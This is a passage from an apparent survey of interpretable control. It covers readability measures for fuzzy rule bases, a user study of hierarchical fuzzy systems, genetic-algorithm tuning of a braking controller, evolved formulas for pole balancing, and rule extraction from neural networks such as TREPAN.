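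They also ask for locality: one rule should mainly determine the output in its own region, and the others should contribute little. The averaging that makes a controller smooth reduces locality. *Interpreting Contrastive Embeddings in Specific Domains with Fuzzy Rules* (2026) makes the related point that a classification is harder to interpret when it rests on more than one rule.

### What the measures count

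A designer comparing two systems usually wants a number, but a constraint is either met or broken, or at best met to a degree. Gacto and colleagues classify measures of readability by whether they concern complexity or meaning, and by whether they apply to the rule base or to the fuzzy partition, which is the group of sets that divides up one input.

| | Rule base | Fuzzy partition |
|---|---|---|
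| Complexity | number of rules, number of conditions | number of sets, number of inputs |
| Meaning | consistency, rules fired at the same time, co-intension | coverage, normality, distinguishability, sum to one, closeness to given sets |

Most of the work that Gacto and colleagues reviewed uses measures from the complexity row, and the number of rules is among the most popular. They consider the total number of conditions a more complete measure because it reflects both the number of rules and their length. Neither count depends on the fuzzy sets, so the flattened braking controller scores as well as the original on both.

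Rule counts can also mislead when the rules are sound. *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* (2025) converts fuzzy rules into crisp ones, whose conditions are plain intervals that a value is either inside or outside. In its example, three fuzzy rules and six crisp rules produce exactly the same boundaries between classes. The fuzzy version is more compact, but a reader has as much to work out with either version to find those boundaries.

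Designers' limits on these counts come largely from psychology. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026), which derives rules from an image model for the digestive tract, still treats seven plus or minus two conditions as the maximum for a readable rule. Alonso and colleagues similarly justify simplicity by the limits of short-term memory. Those limits are a reasonable guide for rules that an operator has to remember, but weaker support for restricting the length of printed rules, because the reader can look back at earlier conditions.

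One way to measure the meaning of fuzzy sets is to compare them with each other, as the overlap measure does. This detects sets that coincide but not sets in the wrong place. For example, if a designer defined "short" as any distance up to 200 metres and "long" as any distance beyond that, the two sets would be distinct, but drivers would not agree with the definitions.

Another option is to compare the sets with earlier ones that people have accepted. Alonso and colleagues describe an index of this type called GM3M, which Gacto and others developed to protect the sets while an evolutionary program tunes them. It is the geometric mean of three scores, for how far each set has moved from its original position, how much its shape has changed and how much of its area still matches:

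GM3M = ∛(displacement score × shape score × area score)

Because the scores are multiplied, one very low score pulls down the whole index, even if the others are high. GM3M would be low for the sets that end at 200 metres if the tuning had started from sensible sets. If it had started from meaningless ones, a perfect score would only mean that the tuning had not changed them.

The co-firing index measures how many rules in the whole rule base fire together. A diagram called the fingram draws each rule as a node and links the rules that fire for the same inputs. In the braking controller, all four nodes would be linked both before and after the flattening. A reader can see from the diagram that the rules should not be read one at a time, but cannot tell from it whether the words in them are true.

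Combined indexes merge several measures into one number. Nauck (2003) proposed an early one in *Measuring interpretability in rule-based classification systems*, and Gacto and colleagues list it among the measures that take account of both complexity and the fuzzy sets. Even a combined index can fail to detect the damage caused by the flattening. Suppose an index divides the share of the input range on which the membership degrees sum to one by the total number of conditions. The braking controller scores 1/8 = 0.125 both before and after the flattening.

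Adding the parts has a different drawback, which is that high scores on some parts can hide a low score on another. *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms* (2020), which is not limited to fuzzy rules, takes a weighted sum of predictivity, stability and simplicity. Simplicity depends on the total length of the rules, and stability on how similar the rules are when the program learns them from two independent samples. With equal weights, a system that scored 0.9 for predictivity, 0.8 for stability and 0.1 for simplicity would get 0.6 overall, the same as one that scored 0.6 on each, even though the first would be nearly unreadable. Stability is still a useful addition, because a user can hardly treat a rule as knowledge about the world if a second sample would have produced a different one.

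Alonso and colleagues conclude that no index is universally accepted. They expect objective indexes to be useful for comparing systems built for the same problem, and subjective ones for adapting a system to a particular user.

### What people said when researchers asked them

Few of these measures were based on readers' judgements. Alonso, Magdalena and González-Rodríguez (2009), in *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index*, tested the most widely used ones against a web poll. The answers varied so much that they seemed at first to have nothing in common, but closer comparison revealed some distinct user profiles. Razak and colleagues report that the poll's participants were also much more confident when ranking systems than when scoring them. Alonso and colleagues concluded that no single numerical index would be widely accepted, and that an index should adapt to the problem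 and the user's criteria.

*Combining users preferences and quality criteria into a new index* builds such an index from the poll. The index can help a designer who knows the client, but scores based on different preferences can't be used to judge which system is easier to read.

Razak and colleagues examined the most popular assumption directly, namely that fewer rules make a system more interpretable. They surveyed 25 people at an international conference on fuzzy systems in Naples in 2017. The task was a standard exercise, to classify iris flowers into three species from four measurements of their petals and sepals. Each participant received cards showing the layout, sets and rules of three systems. One had a single flat rule base. The other two were hierarchical, one a tree ("parallel") and the other a cascade ("serial"). The participants ranked the three systems with two terms per input,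 and then another three with three terms:

| System | Rules | Ranked most interpretable | Ranked least interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, two terms | 16 | 20% | 48% |
| Parallel, two terms | 12 | 76% | 8% |
| Serial, two terms | 12 | 8% | 56% |
| Flat, three terms | 81 | 20% | 60% |
| Parallel, three terms | 27 | 72% | 12% |
| Serial, three terms | 27 | 16% | 40% |

The first places add up to more than 100%, so some participants must have ranked two systems as equal.

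The parallel and serial systems had the same number of rules, yet about three quarters of the participants ranked the parallel one first and very few the serial one. The flat system received five first places and the serial system four, although the flat system had 81 rules and the serial one 27. Counting conditions instead of rules would not have predicted this either, because with three terms the flat system has 81 × 4 = 324 conditions and each hierarchical system has 27 × 2 = 54.

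The layouts may explain this result. In the parallel system every measurement passes through one intermediate result before the final rule base, while in the serial system the first two measurements pass through two, so a reader has to follow a longer chain. The study did not ask participants for their reasons, so this explanation is a guess.

Razak and colleagues also had the participants rank the systems by how complex they were to design, and correlated this ranking with the one for interpretability. Participants who found a flat system simpler to design also tended to find it more interpretable (correlations of 0.42 and 0.41). For the hierarchical systems, the correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.32 and were not statistically significant, but with 25 participants this does not show that there is no connection. The contrast between two systems with equal rule counts is better evidence against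 judging a system by its rules alone.

All 25 participants were fuzzy logic practitioners, and the study recorded their opinions of the systems but did not test whether they could use the systems. A participant might rank a system first and still wrongly predict how it would classify a given flower. Gardeners might have ranked the systems differently, since "petal length is medium" may mean something definite to them.

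In *Toward a Framework for Capturing Interpretability of Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems*, Razak and colleagues went on to design an interpretability index for hierarchical systems with the help of practitioners. In two classification examples, the index matched how interpretable design experts found the systems. The index improves on counting rules, but design experts both shaped it and supplied the standard for judging it, so these results are weak evidence of how interpretable patients or loan applicants would find such systems.

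### Hüllermeier's criticism and the replies

In *Does machine learning need fuzzy logic?*, Hüllermeier (2015) calls the readability of fuzzy models a myth. Many researchers, he writes, equate "fuzzy" with "linguistic" and "linguistic" with "interpretable". To prove that a learned model is interpretable, they would have to present it and inspect it carefully, which they almost never do. At best they compute an index, and he thinks such indexes suggest more objectivity than the subject allows.

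He mainly criticizes fuzzy sets that programs learn from data. Because the data are a random sample, the sets are partly random too, and they match the ordinary meaning of a word "at best by chance". Data also do not fall into groups that correspond to words. The ages of a population, for example, do not form three clusters that a program could label "young", "middle-aged" and "old".

He also doubts that rules are easier to understand than formulas. Medical researchers care about interpretability, yet they commonly use logistic regression and hardly ever use rule models. Logistic regression is a formula in which each coefficient gives the direction and strength of one factor's influence, such as that of smoking on lung cancer. The researchers' preference fairly challenges the assumption that words are always clearer, but they are trained to read such formulas. Their patients might find the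 coefficients no easier than the rules.

Hüllermeier's conclusion is also stronger than his evidence supports. He holds that current methods for learning fuzzy models produce models no more interpretable than others, and often less so. He supports this with arguments and examples but reports no experiment in which people tried to understand both kinds of model. He does describe the article as a subjective position paper, and he accepts that fuzzy logic can help build interpretable models.

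In reply, Alonso and Mencar cite his criticism and acknowledge that results on the interpretability of fuzzy systems rest mostly on "common-sense arguments and heuristic approaches". They see this as a reason for new research and maintain that fuzzy systems can be interpretable if designed carefully. Alonso and colleagues likewise hold that fuzzy logic is necessary but not sufficient for modelling what people express in words. Both sides therefore agree that fuzzy sets alone do not guarantee interpretability. They disagree about whether constraints can make learned sets meaningful, and an index computed from those same constraints cannot show which side is right.

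Hüllermeier argues that only someone who knows irises can make sense of "petal length is medium", whereas "petal length between 3.5 and 5.1" is clear to everyone. He is right about a single condition, and an interface could print the range next to the word. But translating all the rules into intervals can require more rules, as when the three fuzzy rules became six crisp ones. It also replaces a gradual change with a sudden one, so a petal of length 5.2 would no longer count as medium.

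Hüllermeier traces the good reputation of fuzzy systems to the time when experts wrote the rules. The expert produced the model and understood it because it was close to what she already had in mind. When a program learns the model, she becomes its consumer. He suggests that an expert can supply the rules in words while a program fits the numbers to data, as other researchers did successfully in the dyeing example. This keeps the structure familiar to the expert. The end user, however, was always a consumer. A loan applicant did not choose what "high income" means, whether a program or a banker defined it, and a rule that is clear to the banker may still mislead the applicant.

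## Genetic algorithms: explaining the result, the search and the evolved controller

An engineer may be happy with the words in the four braking rules but unsure about the brake settings of 90%, 40%, 30% and 0%. She can keep the words and the fuzzy sets and let a genetic algorithm search for better settings. The finished rule base will look like one she wrote herself, even though nobody had a reason for choosing any of the new settings.

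### One generation

The engineer first needs an encoding, a way to write each candidate solution as data. Four brake settings in a fixed order are enough, one each for "short and fast", "short and slow", "long and fast" and "long and slow". The handwritten controller is then (90, 40, 30, 0). Such a string of numbers is called a chromosome, and each number is a gene.

She also needs a fitness function to score the candidates. Suppose a skilled driver braked at 57% when the gap was 20 metres and the closing speed 6 m/s, at 65% when they were 10 metres and 5 m/s, and at 60% when they were 30 metres and 10 m/s. A candidate's penalty is the average difference, in percentage points, between its braking and the driver's in these three situations. The program starts with four random candidates:

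| Candidate | Short, fast | Short, slow | Long, fast | Long, slow | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 4.0 |
| B | 100 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 5.0 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 8.5 |
| D | 40 | 80 | 10 | 40 | 16.5 |

The program selects parents in small tournaments. It draws A and D at random and keeps A, which has the lower penalty, then draws B and C and keeps B. It recombines the parents by cutting both at a random place, here after the second number, and swapping the tails. The children are (80, 50, 40, 0) and (100, 20, 20, 10). It then mutates the second child by slightly changing a randomly chosen number, which gives (100, 28, 20, 10). The first child has a penalty of 0 and the second now has 0.5. Both join A and B in the next generation, and the cycle repeats.

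Real searches rarely succeed so quickly. In *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017) ran 1,000 candidates for 1,000 generations on their harder tasks. They filled 30% of each new generation with random candidates, because smaller and less varied populations often converged on mediocre solutions too early.

A user who asks why the winning settings (80, 50, 40, 0) are good can find the answer in the fitness function. The record of the run shows why the search arrived at them, and the finished rules show what the controller does with them. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods for explaining all three.

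### Why the settings are good

One way to explain a solution is to change one part at a time and observe the effect. Raising the "short and fast" setting by 10 changes the braking at 20 metres and 6 m/s by 4.5 points, while raising the "long and fast" setting by 10 changes it by 1.5. These figures are the rules' firing strengths multiplied by 10. The effect on the penalty, which covers all three situations, is 4.8 points for "short and fast", 2.7 for "short and slow", 2.2 for "long and fast" and 0.3 for "long and slow".

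The handwritten controller sets "short and fast" to 90 and also has a penalty of 0, although the engineer would conclude from this list that the setting has to be close to 80. If she raises "short and fast" by 10 and lowers "short and slow" and "long and fast" by 10 each, the changes cancel in all three situations. Changing one setting at a time cannot reveal this, but a comparison with nearby alternatives can if it changes several settings together.

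The driver's record sets only three conditions: "short and fast" plus "short and slow" must equal 130, "short and fast" plus "long and fast" must equal 120, and "long and slow" must be 0. These conditions fully explain why the settings score well, but they do not single out 80. The settings (30, 100, 90, 0) also score perfectly. With a gap of 10 metres, that controller brakes fully when the vehicles keep the same speed but at only 30% when they close at 10 m/s. It would be dangerous on the road, even though it matches the driver in every situation the engineer scored.

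One reason to explain optimised solutions, given in an earlier version of the survey (also titled *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*), is that an optimiser only improves the function it has been given, and an explanation may reveal that a solution exploits a loophole in that function. An explanation can also identify which parts of a solution the user is free to change. For example, a passenger who dislikes hard braking could reasonably ask for 80 instead of 90, since the record gives no grounds for preferring either.

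Testing alternatives is quick for the braking controller but slow when each score requires a long simulation. For such cases, Zhou and colleagues describe fitting a surrogate of the fitness function to the candidates that the search has already scored. Researchers can then probe the surrogate for each variable's influence and for relationships between variables. However, a surrogate with only a separate term for each brake setting could not represent how the settings offset each other. A surrogate is also least reliable where the search has tried few candidates, and the alternative that a user asks about may be in such a region.

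In problems with several objectives, a method called innovisation extracts design principles that the best solutions share, much like the two sums in the braking example. The MAP-Elites algorithm keeps the best candidate it finds for each combination of features that the user has chosen. If one feature were the strength of emergency braking, the engineer would see that gentle and hard braking both had perfect scores, and that she had to choose between them on other grounds. Such collections may contain thousands of solutions, so researchers have used genetic programming to summarise them in a small set of rules.

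### Why the search arrived there

The program can easily keep a record of ancestry. The winning controller took 80 and 50 from candidate A and 40 and 0 from candidate B. At 30 metres and 10 m/s, A braked too gently and B too hard, and each could repair the other's flaw. This record accurately shows where the numbers came from, but it leaves out the luck involved. The program placed the cut after the second number at random. If it had cut the parents after the first or third number, every child would have scored worse than A. A complete explanation of why the first number is 80 therefore includes the random choice of where to cut.

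An engineer who saves the random number generator's starting value can replay the run exactly and learn every event that led to the result. She still won't find a reason for the cut, because it was chosen at random.

A list of ancestors becomes unreadable for longer runs, so researchers use plots instead. Zhou and colleagues describe plots that trace the lineage of solutions, and search trajectory networks, which map the path of a search through the space of possible solutions. A trajectory can show when the search found its best solution, and whether it stopped improving too soon or got stuck at a solution that was better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Statistical methods such as principal component analysis reduce each generation to a few dominant features, so readers can follow the run on a two-dimensional chart.

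Landscape analysis examines the problem the search was given, treating the penalty as the height of the ground at each possible solution. In the braking problem, this ground has a straight valley with a level floor. The handwritten controller, the evolved one and the dangerous one all lie on that floor, so they have the same penalty. The slope explains why the search moved down into the valley, but where it stopped on the floor was due to chance.

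Repeating the search is a good way to separate the two. Several runs of the braking search would probably end with different "short and fast" settings but the same two sums. Hein and colleagues found something similar when evolving formulas to balance a pole on a cart. In ten independent runs, the formulas used the same measurements with nearly the same relative weights, and often differed only in a factor that multiplied the whole formula. The weights therefore likely reflect the task, while the factor may be partly due to chance.

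An algorithm can also be biased towards some regions of the search space. This bias recurs in every run, so it looks like a feature of the problem. To detect it, researchers run the algorithm on a fitness function that returns random numbers. No candidate is really better than any other, so if the results still cluster in one region, the algorithm must be the cause. *Performance and Explainability Requirements of Evolutionary Algorithms in Real-World Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026) warns that solutions supplied at the start can also strongly influence the search, and finds that guarantees for the results are often difficult to provide. A user who asks whether a better controller exists will therefore rarely get a definite answer.

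Much of the recent work on explaining searches is for algorithm designers. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025) calls for benchmarks that show why and when each component of an algorithm matters, now that language models can write new search algorithms automatically. A driver has little use for that information. The history of the search matters to her mainly if it shows that some feature of the controller is arbitrary.

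### Evolving fuzzy rules

A user can find out what the evolved braking controller does by reading its four rules and splitting its output among them, as with the handwritten version. The rules are no harder to read here because the search changed only their brake settings. Such a search can also change more of a controller. In *Evolutionary Fuzzy Systems for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Fernandez, del Jesus and colleagues distinguish tuning, which adjusts an existing system, from learning, which builds parts of the system.

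Researchers began combining genetic algorithms with fuzzy systems around 1990, and the early encodings differed in what they left to the search. Karr encoded the fuzzy sets of a controller and let the algorithm tune them. Thrift encoded the whole table of rules, using 0 for an empty cell, so the search could also determine the number of rules. Valenzuela-Rendón made each chromosome a single rule, so the rule base was spread over the population. A rule in such a system may have survived because of the other rules, which makes it harder to justify by itself.

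Each choice can reduce readability in a different way. Tuning the fuzzy sets can pull them away from the ordinary meaning of their words, as when someone flattened "short" and "long" without changing the braking. According to Fernandez and colleagues, the most popular approach is to fix evenly spaced sets in advance and evolve only the rules, which avoids this problem. Other methods delete unnecessary rules, or leave the rules and sets alone and tune the inference or the defuzzification. Tuning the inference keeps only the wording of the rules readable, although Fernandez and colleagues hold that it preserves the readability of the rules themselves.

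The engineer may want a controller that is both accurate and readable, but these goals usually conflict, according to Fernandez and colleagues. With a multi-objective evolutionary algorithm, she doesn't have to decide in advance how to weigh them. The algorithm returns a Pareto front, a set of solutions that can't be improved on one goal without getting worse on the other. One controller on the front might have two rules and a moderate error, and another six rules and a smaller error. However, the search can only trade off what it can measure, and the number of rules doesn't reflect what the words in them mean.

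*Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Controllers using Particle Swarm Optimization and Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2018) compares two ways of producing fuzzy controllers without an expert. The first fixes the inputs and the number of rules beforehand, then tunes the numerical parameters with particle swarm optimisation, a relative of the genetic algorithm in which candidates move through the search space towards the best positions found so far. The second uses an evolutionary search to choose the inputs, the number of rules and the parameters together, and returns a Pareto front of controllers. Both used a similar amount of computing.

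The wider evolutionary search did worse on the task of swinging a pole upright. At a size of 63 (two rules with four inputs each), its best controller had a penalty of 48.9, compared with a median of 47.1 for the tuned controllers. The search could in principle have produced the same controllers, but it covered many more possibilities.

On the industrial benchmark, the order reversed and the evolutionary search did better. This benchmark simulates a plant with features that make gas and wind turbines hard to control, such as delayed effects and noisy measurements. The methods could use the last 30 values of each of the plant's six observable quantities, or 180 inputs in total. After a preliminary step selected inputs, the tuned controllers needed a size of at least 129 to reach an adequate penalty of about 5,700, while the evolutionary search achieved 5,635 with a size of 94.

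A larger error in a small rule base is therefore not necessarily the result of making it readable. Tuning found better small controllers for the pole than evolutionary search did, while evolutionary search found better ones for the plant. An engineer who had tried only one method would have overestimated, on one of the tasks, how much accuracy is lost by keeping the rule base small.

### Evolving formulas and decision trees

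Genetic programming evolves programs or formulas instead of lists of numbers. It represents a formula as a tree, with operations such as "+" at the branching points, and constants or measurements at the ends of the branches. Recombination cuts a branch from each of two parents and swaps them. The trees tend to grow when nothing restricts their size, which researchers call bloat. Hein and colleagues simplified some of the trees automatically, for instance by replacing the sum of two constants with a single constant, and recorded the best formula of every size.

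A controller's size was measured by adding up the weights of its parts. Each constant, measurement, addition, subtraction or multiplication has a weight of 1, a division has a weight of 2, and an "if" has a weight of 5. The weights were meant to be adjustable, so that the experts who receive a controller can say beforehand which operations they find easy to read.

The evolved formulas can be very short. In the mountain car task, a car with a weak engine must first roll back to gain enough momentum to climb a hill. The smallest evolved controller, with a size of 1, sets the force equal to the car's velocity. A user can understand without technical knowledge that it always pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. This controller gets the car to the top, though larger formulas do so in fewer steps.

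A longer formula may be readable and still puzzling. Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020), in *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, report this evolved controller for balancing a pole on a cart:

force = 6.98 × pole angle + 2 × angular speed + cart position + 0.94 × cart speed

The evolved formula has a size of 13 by the weights above, and its four terms show exactly what each measurement contributes. An engineer can also compare it with a controller that Hein and colleagues derived by a standard method of control theory. The ratio of the first two coefficients is 3.5 in the evolved formula and 3.8 in the derived one, so the search found something close to a known solution.

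When the cart is to the right of its target, the third term pushes it further to the right. A lay reader would probably think this was a mistake, but it is correct, because the push tips the pole to the left and the cart then has to move left to catch it. The reader can see from the formula what the controller does, but needs some mechanics to understand why it works.

The same method also produced a formula that balanced the pole on a physical cart with cheap, noisy sensors. The method used about 17,000 recorded steps in which a person drove the cart with a game pad. Hein and colleagues call this formula interpretable as well, although one of its terms divides the pole's angle nine steps earlier by the sum of 0.65 and its angular speed eight steps earlier. The reason for that term is hard to put into words, but an engineer can see at once that it becomes enormous if the angular speed comes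 close to −0.65, and can check whether that could happen. Such a weakness would be much harder to find in a neural network.

Evolved decision trees suit tasks in which the controller chooses among a few distinct actions. A tree is a series of questions, such as whether the gap is below 30 metres, and the answers lead to an action. Standard tree-building programs choose one question at a time and never revise it, while an evolutionary search scores complete trees. Zhou and colleagues describe methods in which evolution designs the questions and reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards and penalties, selects the action at the end of each path. An interface can explain an action by listing the answers that led to it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another evolutionary method, Cartesian genetic programming, which assembles a readable controller from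 a given set of functions.

### What readability cost in the experiments

Hein and colleagues directly tested how much performance is lost with such controllers. In the 2017 study, they first used recorded data to train neural networks to predict how each system would respond to an action. The evolutionary search then scored its formulas using these networks as models of the system. The researchers used the same models to train a second kind of network to control the system. They also measured the size of this second network, as the size of the formula needed to write it out in full.

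| Task | Size of network | Its penalty on the model | Evolved formulas on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 1,581 | 41.0 | median 41.8 from size 5 |
| Pole balancing | 2,471 | 27.1 | median 27.5 or lower from size 13 |
| Industrial benchmark | 43,617 | 165.5 | median worse, one run slightly better |

On the practice models, the readable formulas performed slightly worse than the network. The researchers then tested the controllers on the benchmarks themselves, which are also simulations but do not share the practice models' errors. In pole balancing and on the industrial benchmark, the typical formula of size 11 or more outperformed the network. Hein and colleagues conclude that the networks had exploited inaccuracies in the practice models, while the formulas were too simple to do so. They also tried evolving formulas to imitate the network's actions, which worked for the mountain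 car but failed on the industrial benchmark.

The 2020 study compared more methods on pole balancing, all with the same 10,000 recorded steps. A controller incurred no penalty while the pole was nearly upright and the cart near its target, a small penalty otherwise, and a large one after a failure. The figures for the learned controllers are averages over ten runs:

| Controller | Penalty on the model | Penalty on the benchmark |
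|---|---|---|
| Linear formula from control theory | 2.23 | 3.01 |
| PID, tuned by hand | 2.03 | 3.04 |
| Neural network, tuned by particle swarm | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| Neural network that rates actions | 2.71 | 5.4 |
| Planner that searches for each action anew | 1.25 | 4.20 |
| Fuzzy rules, tuned by particle swarm | 1.82 | 2.69 |
| Fuzzy rules, evolved | 1.81 | 2.80 |
| Formulas, evolved | 1.88 | 2.71 |

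All three families of readable controllers did better on the benchmark than either network, but they beat the better network by at most 5%. The planner had by far the lowest penalty on the model but one of the highest on the benchmark. It can choose any action, so it is especially free to exploit the model's errors.

The figures for rules and formulas are for the best controllers of any size, which may not be the most readable. The small ones were nearly as good. A controller with two fuzzy rules had a penalty of 2.72, and the formula with four terms had 2.73. Using four or six rules instead of two lowered the penalty only to a median of 2.69. The simplest controller, with two rules and only three of the four measurements, did noticeably worse, with a penalty of 3.30.

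These results show that a more readable controller does not always perform worse. People may assume it does if they look only at performance in training, where the flexible methods do better.

### How far the results reach

Zhou and colleagues define the complexity of a problem as that of the simplest model that solves it to the desired accuracy. A controller can be made that simple and still be accurate enough, but simplifying it further reduces its accuracy. Pole balancing has a good solution with four terms, so a network with thousands of parts is unnecessary. The industrial benchmark is stronger evidence that a simple controller can be accurate, because nobody could have known beforehand that a few of its 180 inputs would be enough. But no one can tell in advance how complex the simplest solution to a new problem is, and for some problems it may be too complex for anyone to read.

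The networks used for comparison in these experiments were also limited. They were small, with 10 to 20 units in each layer, and learned from a fixed set of records and an imperfect model. A network trained on the real system would have had no model errors to exploit and might have performed best.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) compared several kinds of controller and found that the best compromise depends on the task, with a decision tree best for the video game Pong and a small neural network best for landing a simulated spacecraft. *BASIL* (2025) reports evolved rules that perform comparably to leading deep networks on three standard small tasks: pole balancing, the mountain car and a two-link pendulum. For factory scheduling, *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) builds readable programs with reinforcement learning instead of evolution.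 It finds that deeper programs perform better but are harder to understand, and limits the depth to four.

Another limitation is that Hein and colleagues did not ask anyone to read their controllers. They say that they declare a class of models, such as fuzzy rules or formulas, to be interpretable and then optimise within it. The experiments therefore measure how much performance is lost when controllers are kept small and built from familiar parts.

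If an operator asks why the plant doesn't use a simpler controller, the engineer can use the Pareto front to show her the simpler ones and their penalties, which a single controller doesn't provide. In the pole-balancing study, for example, ignoring one of the four measurements would have raised the penalty from 2.72 to 3.30. People have to decide whether simpler rules are worth that increase, and the operator may weigh it differently from the engineer who chose the controller.

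## Neural controllers: turning weights into rules, trees and features

The evolved controllers were readable because Hein and colleagues restricted the search to fuzzy rules and short formulas. Neural network training, by contrast, does not favour weights that a person can read. An engineer who wants to explain a network's behaviour can analyse its units, fit a readable model to its outputs, or design the network so that its parts correspond to parts of rules.

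### A network that brakes

A very small network can do the job of the four braking rules. This invented one takes the gap d and the closing speed v and passes them to three units. Each unit passes on its weighted sum if it is positive, and otherwise 0. The output multiplies each unit's value by a further weight and adds up the results. At a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 6 m/s, the calculation runs as follows:

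| Unit | Weighted sum | Value | Output weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.5 − 0.25d + 0.6v | 11.1 | 5 | 55.5 |
| B | 1 − 0.1d + 0.4v | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| C | 2.5 − 0.05d − 0.2v | 0.3 | −5 | −1.5 |

The brake goes to 57.5%, compared with 57% for the fuzzy controller with product strengths. At gaps from 10 to 50 metres and closing speeds up to 10 m/s, the two controllers never differ by more than 1.25 percentage points.

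The table correctly traces every signal in the network, but it wouldn't help a driver who asked why the vehicle braked. Unit A supplies nearly all the braking, but its value of 11.1 mixes metres with metres per second and doesn't measure anything on the road.

The trace also depends on details that don't affect the braking. Suppose an engineer gives unit A the sum 50 − d + 4v with an output weight of 1, and unit C the sum −1.25 + 0.025d + 0.1v with an output weight of −10. The new network brakes exactly like the old one over the same range. But at 20 metres and 6 m/s, unit A now contributes 54 points and unit C contributes nothing, so "Unit C reduced the braking" is true of the old network and false of the new one.

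### Rules from single units

Methods that turn a trained network into rules or a tree go by the name of rule extraction. Some of them work through the network unit by unit. In the braking network this gives an exact result. Unit A is never switched off in the range above, unit B is on when v is greater than 0.25d − 2.5, and unit C is on when v is less than 12.5 − 0.25d. At 20 metres these limits are 2.5 and 7.5 m/s, so at 6 m/s all three units are on, and their sums combine into one rule:

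IF v is between 0.25d − 2.5 and 12.5 − 0.25d THEN brake = 52.5 − 1.25d + 5v

Three more rules cover the other combinations of B and C. Both versions of the network give the same four rules, so the rules describe how the network brakes, regardless of how it is wired. A driver could also make some use of them. Near the present situation, braking increases by 1.25 points for each metre the gap shrinks and by 5 points for each extra metre per second of closing speed.

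This exact method soon produces too many rules. Twenty units with ten inputs can divide the possible situations into as many as 616,666 regions, each with its own formula.

Earlier networks mostly used units whose output changes smoothly, without a sharp corner at zero, so extraction programs had to approximate each unit as a switch that is either on or off. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik criticise several such methods because they write only rules in which every condition must hold, and typically produce far too many to understand. For example, a unit that switches on when at least five of ten symptoms are present requires 252 such rules, one for each set of five symptoms, although a person could describe the condition as "at least five of these ten".

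### Questioning the network: TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik's own program, TREPAN, dates from the mid-1990s and never looks at the units. It uses the network as an oracle, which means that it presents cases and records the network's answers, and it fits a decision tree to them. In their experiments it worked like this:

1. The network classifies all its training examples.
2. TREPAN picks the branch of the tree that most needs another question. To rank the branches, it multiplies the share of cases that reach each one by the share of those cases on which tree and network disagree.
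3. It makes up further cases that would reach this branch, and the network classifies them, until there are at least 1,000 cases to work with.
4. It finds the single question that best separates the network's answers, then tries to improve it by adding conditions, as in "at least two of these three".
5. It stops dividing a branch when nearly all cases there get the same answer, and stops altogether when the tree has 15 questions.

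In step 2, a branch scores 0.04 if 40% of cases reach it and there is disagreement on 10% of those. A branch that 10% of cases reach, with disagreement on half of them, scores 0.05, so it gets the next question.

Craven and Shavlik compared the trees with those of C4.5, a standard program that builds trees directly from data. The tasks were to diagnose heart disease, to recognise two kinds of DNA sequence, and to tell the party of members of Congress from their votes:

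| Task | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of C4.5 tree | Accuracy of TREPAN tree | TREPAN's agreement with network | Questions, C4.5 / TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

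The trees extracted from the networks were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, though the difference was not statistically significant for the promoters. TREPAN probably did better because it can have the network label as many made-up cases as it needs, while an ordinary tree program has few examples left when it chooses the questions near the bottom of the tree. TREPAN's questions are longer, so the saving in size is smaller than it appears from the last column. For heart disease, its tree contained 20.8 conditions in total, compared with 17.5 for C4.5.

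The tree reproduces most of the network's answers, but not how the network computed them. The two disagree on about one patient in 17 for heart disease and one sequence in seven for the promoters. When they disagree about a patient, that patient would read reasons for a diagnosis the network did not make. An interface could run both models and withhold the tree's reasons when their answers differ, but it could not detect cases where both give the same diagnosis for different reasons.

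Another weakness is that TREPAN's made-up cases can be unrealistic. It draws each feature separately, according to how often each value occurs in the data, so it may generate a patient with an age and blood pressure that never occur together. Some of the tree's 15 questions may then describe how the network handles such patients.

Later work extracted other kinds of models. Faifer, Janikow and Krawiec, in *Extracting fuzzy symbolic representation from artificial neural networks*, extended TREPAN to fuzzy decision trees. Sherstnev (2023), in *Self-Configuring Evolutionary Algorithms Based Design of Hybrid Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, fitted fuzzy rules to a network's outputs on breast cancer cases. These rules needed about half as many conditions as rules fitted to the original data.

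### A network that is already a rule base

Extracting rules from one type of network, the radial-basis network, requires no approximation. Each unit has a centre, which is a point in the space of possible inputs, and responds more weakly the further an input is from that centre. Jang and Sun (1993), in *Functional equivalence between radial basis function networks and fuzzy inference systems*, showed that such a network and a fuzzy system can compute the same function.

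The proof takes only a few lines. With two inputs, a unit with its centre at (cᵢ₁, cᵢ₂) and width σᵢ computes

βᵢ = exp(−[(x₁ − cᵢ₁)² + (x₂ − cᵢ₂)²] / σᵢ²)

Because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, this equals

βᵢ = exp(−(x₁ − cᵢ₁)² / σᵢ²) × exp(−(x₂ − cᵢ₂)² / σᵢ²)

Each factor depends on one input only and falls from 1 towards 0 in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve. It is therefore a membership degree, in a fuzzy set that one could call "x₁ is about cᵢ₁". The product of the two degrees is the firing strength of a rule with "and" as multiplication. If the network then averages the units' output constants yᵢ, weighted by their responses, its output is

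y = Σ βᵢyᵢ / Σ βᵢ

which is the formula for a Takagi-Sugeno-Kang system with constants in its THEN parts.

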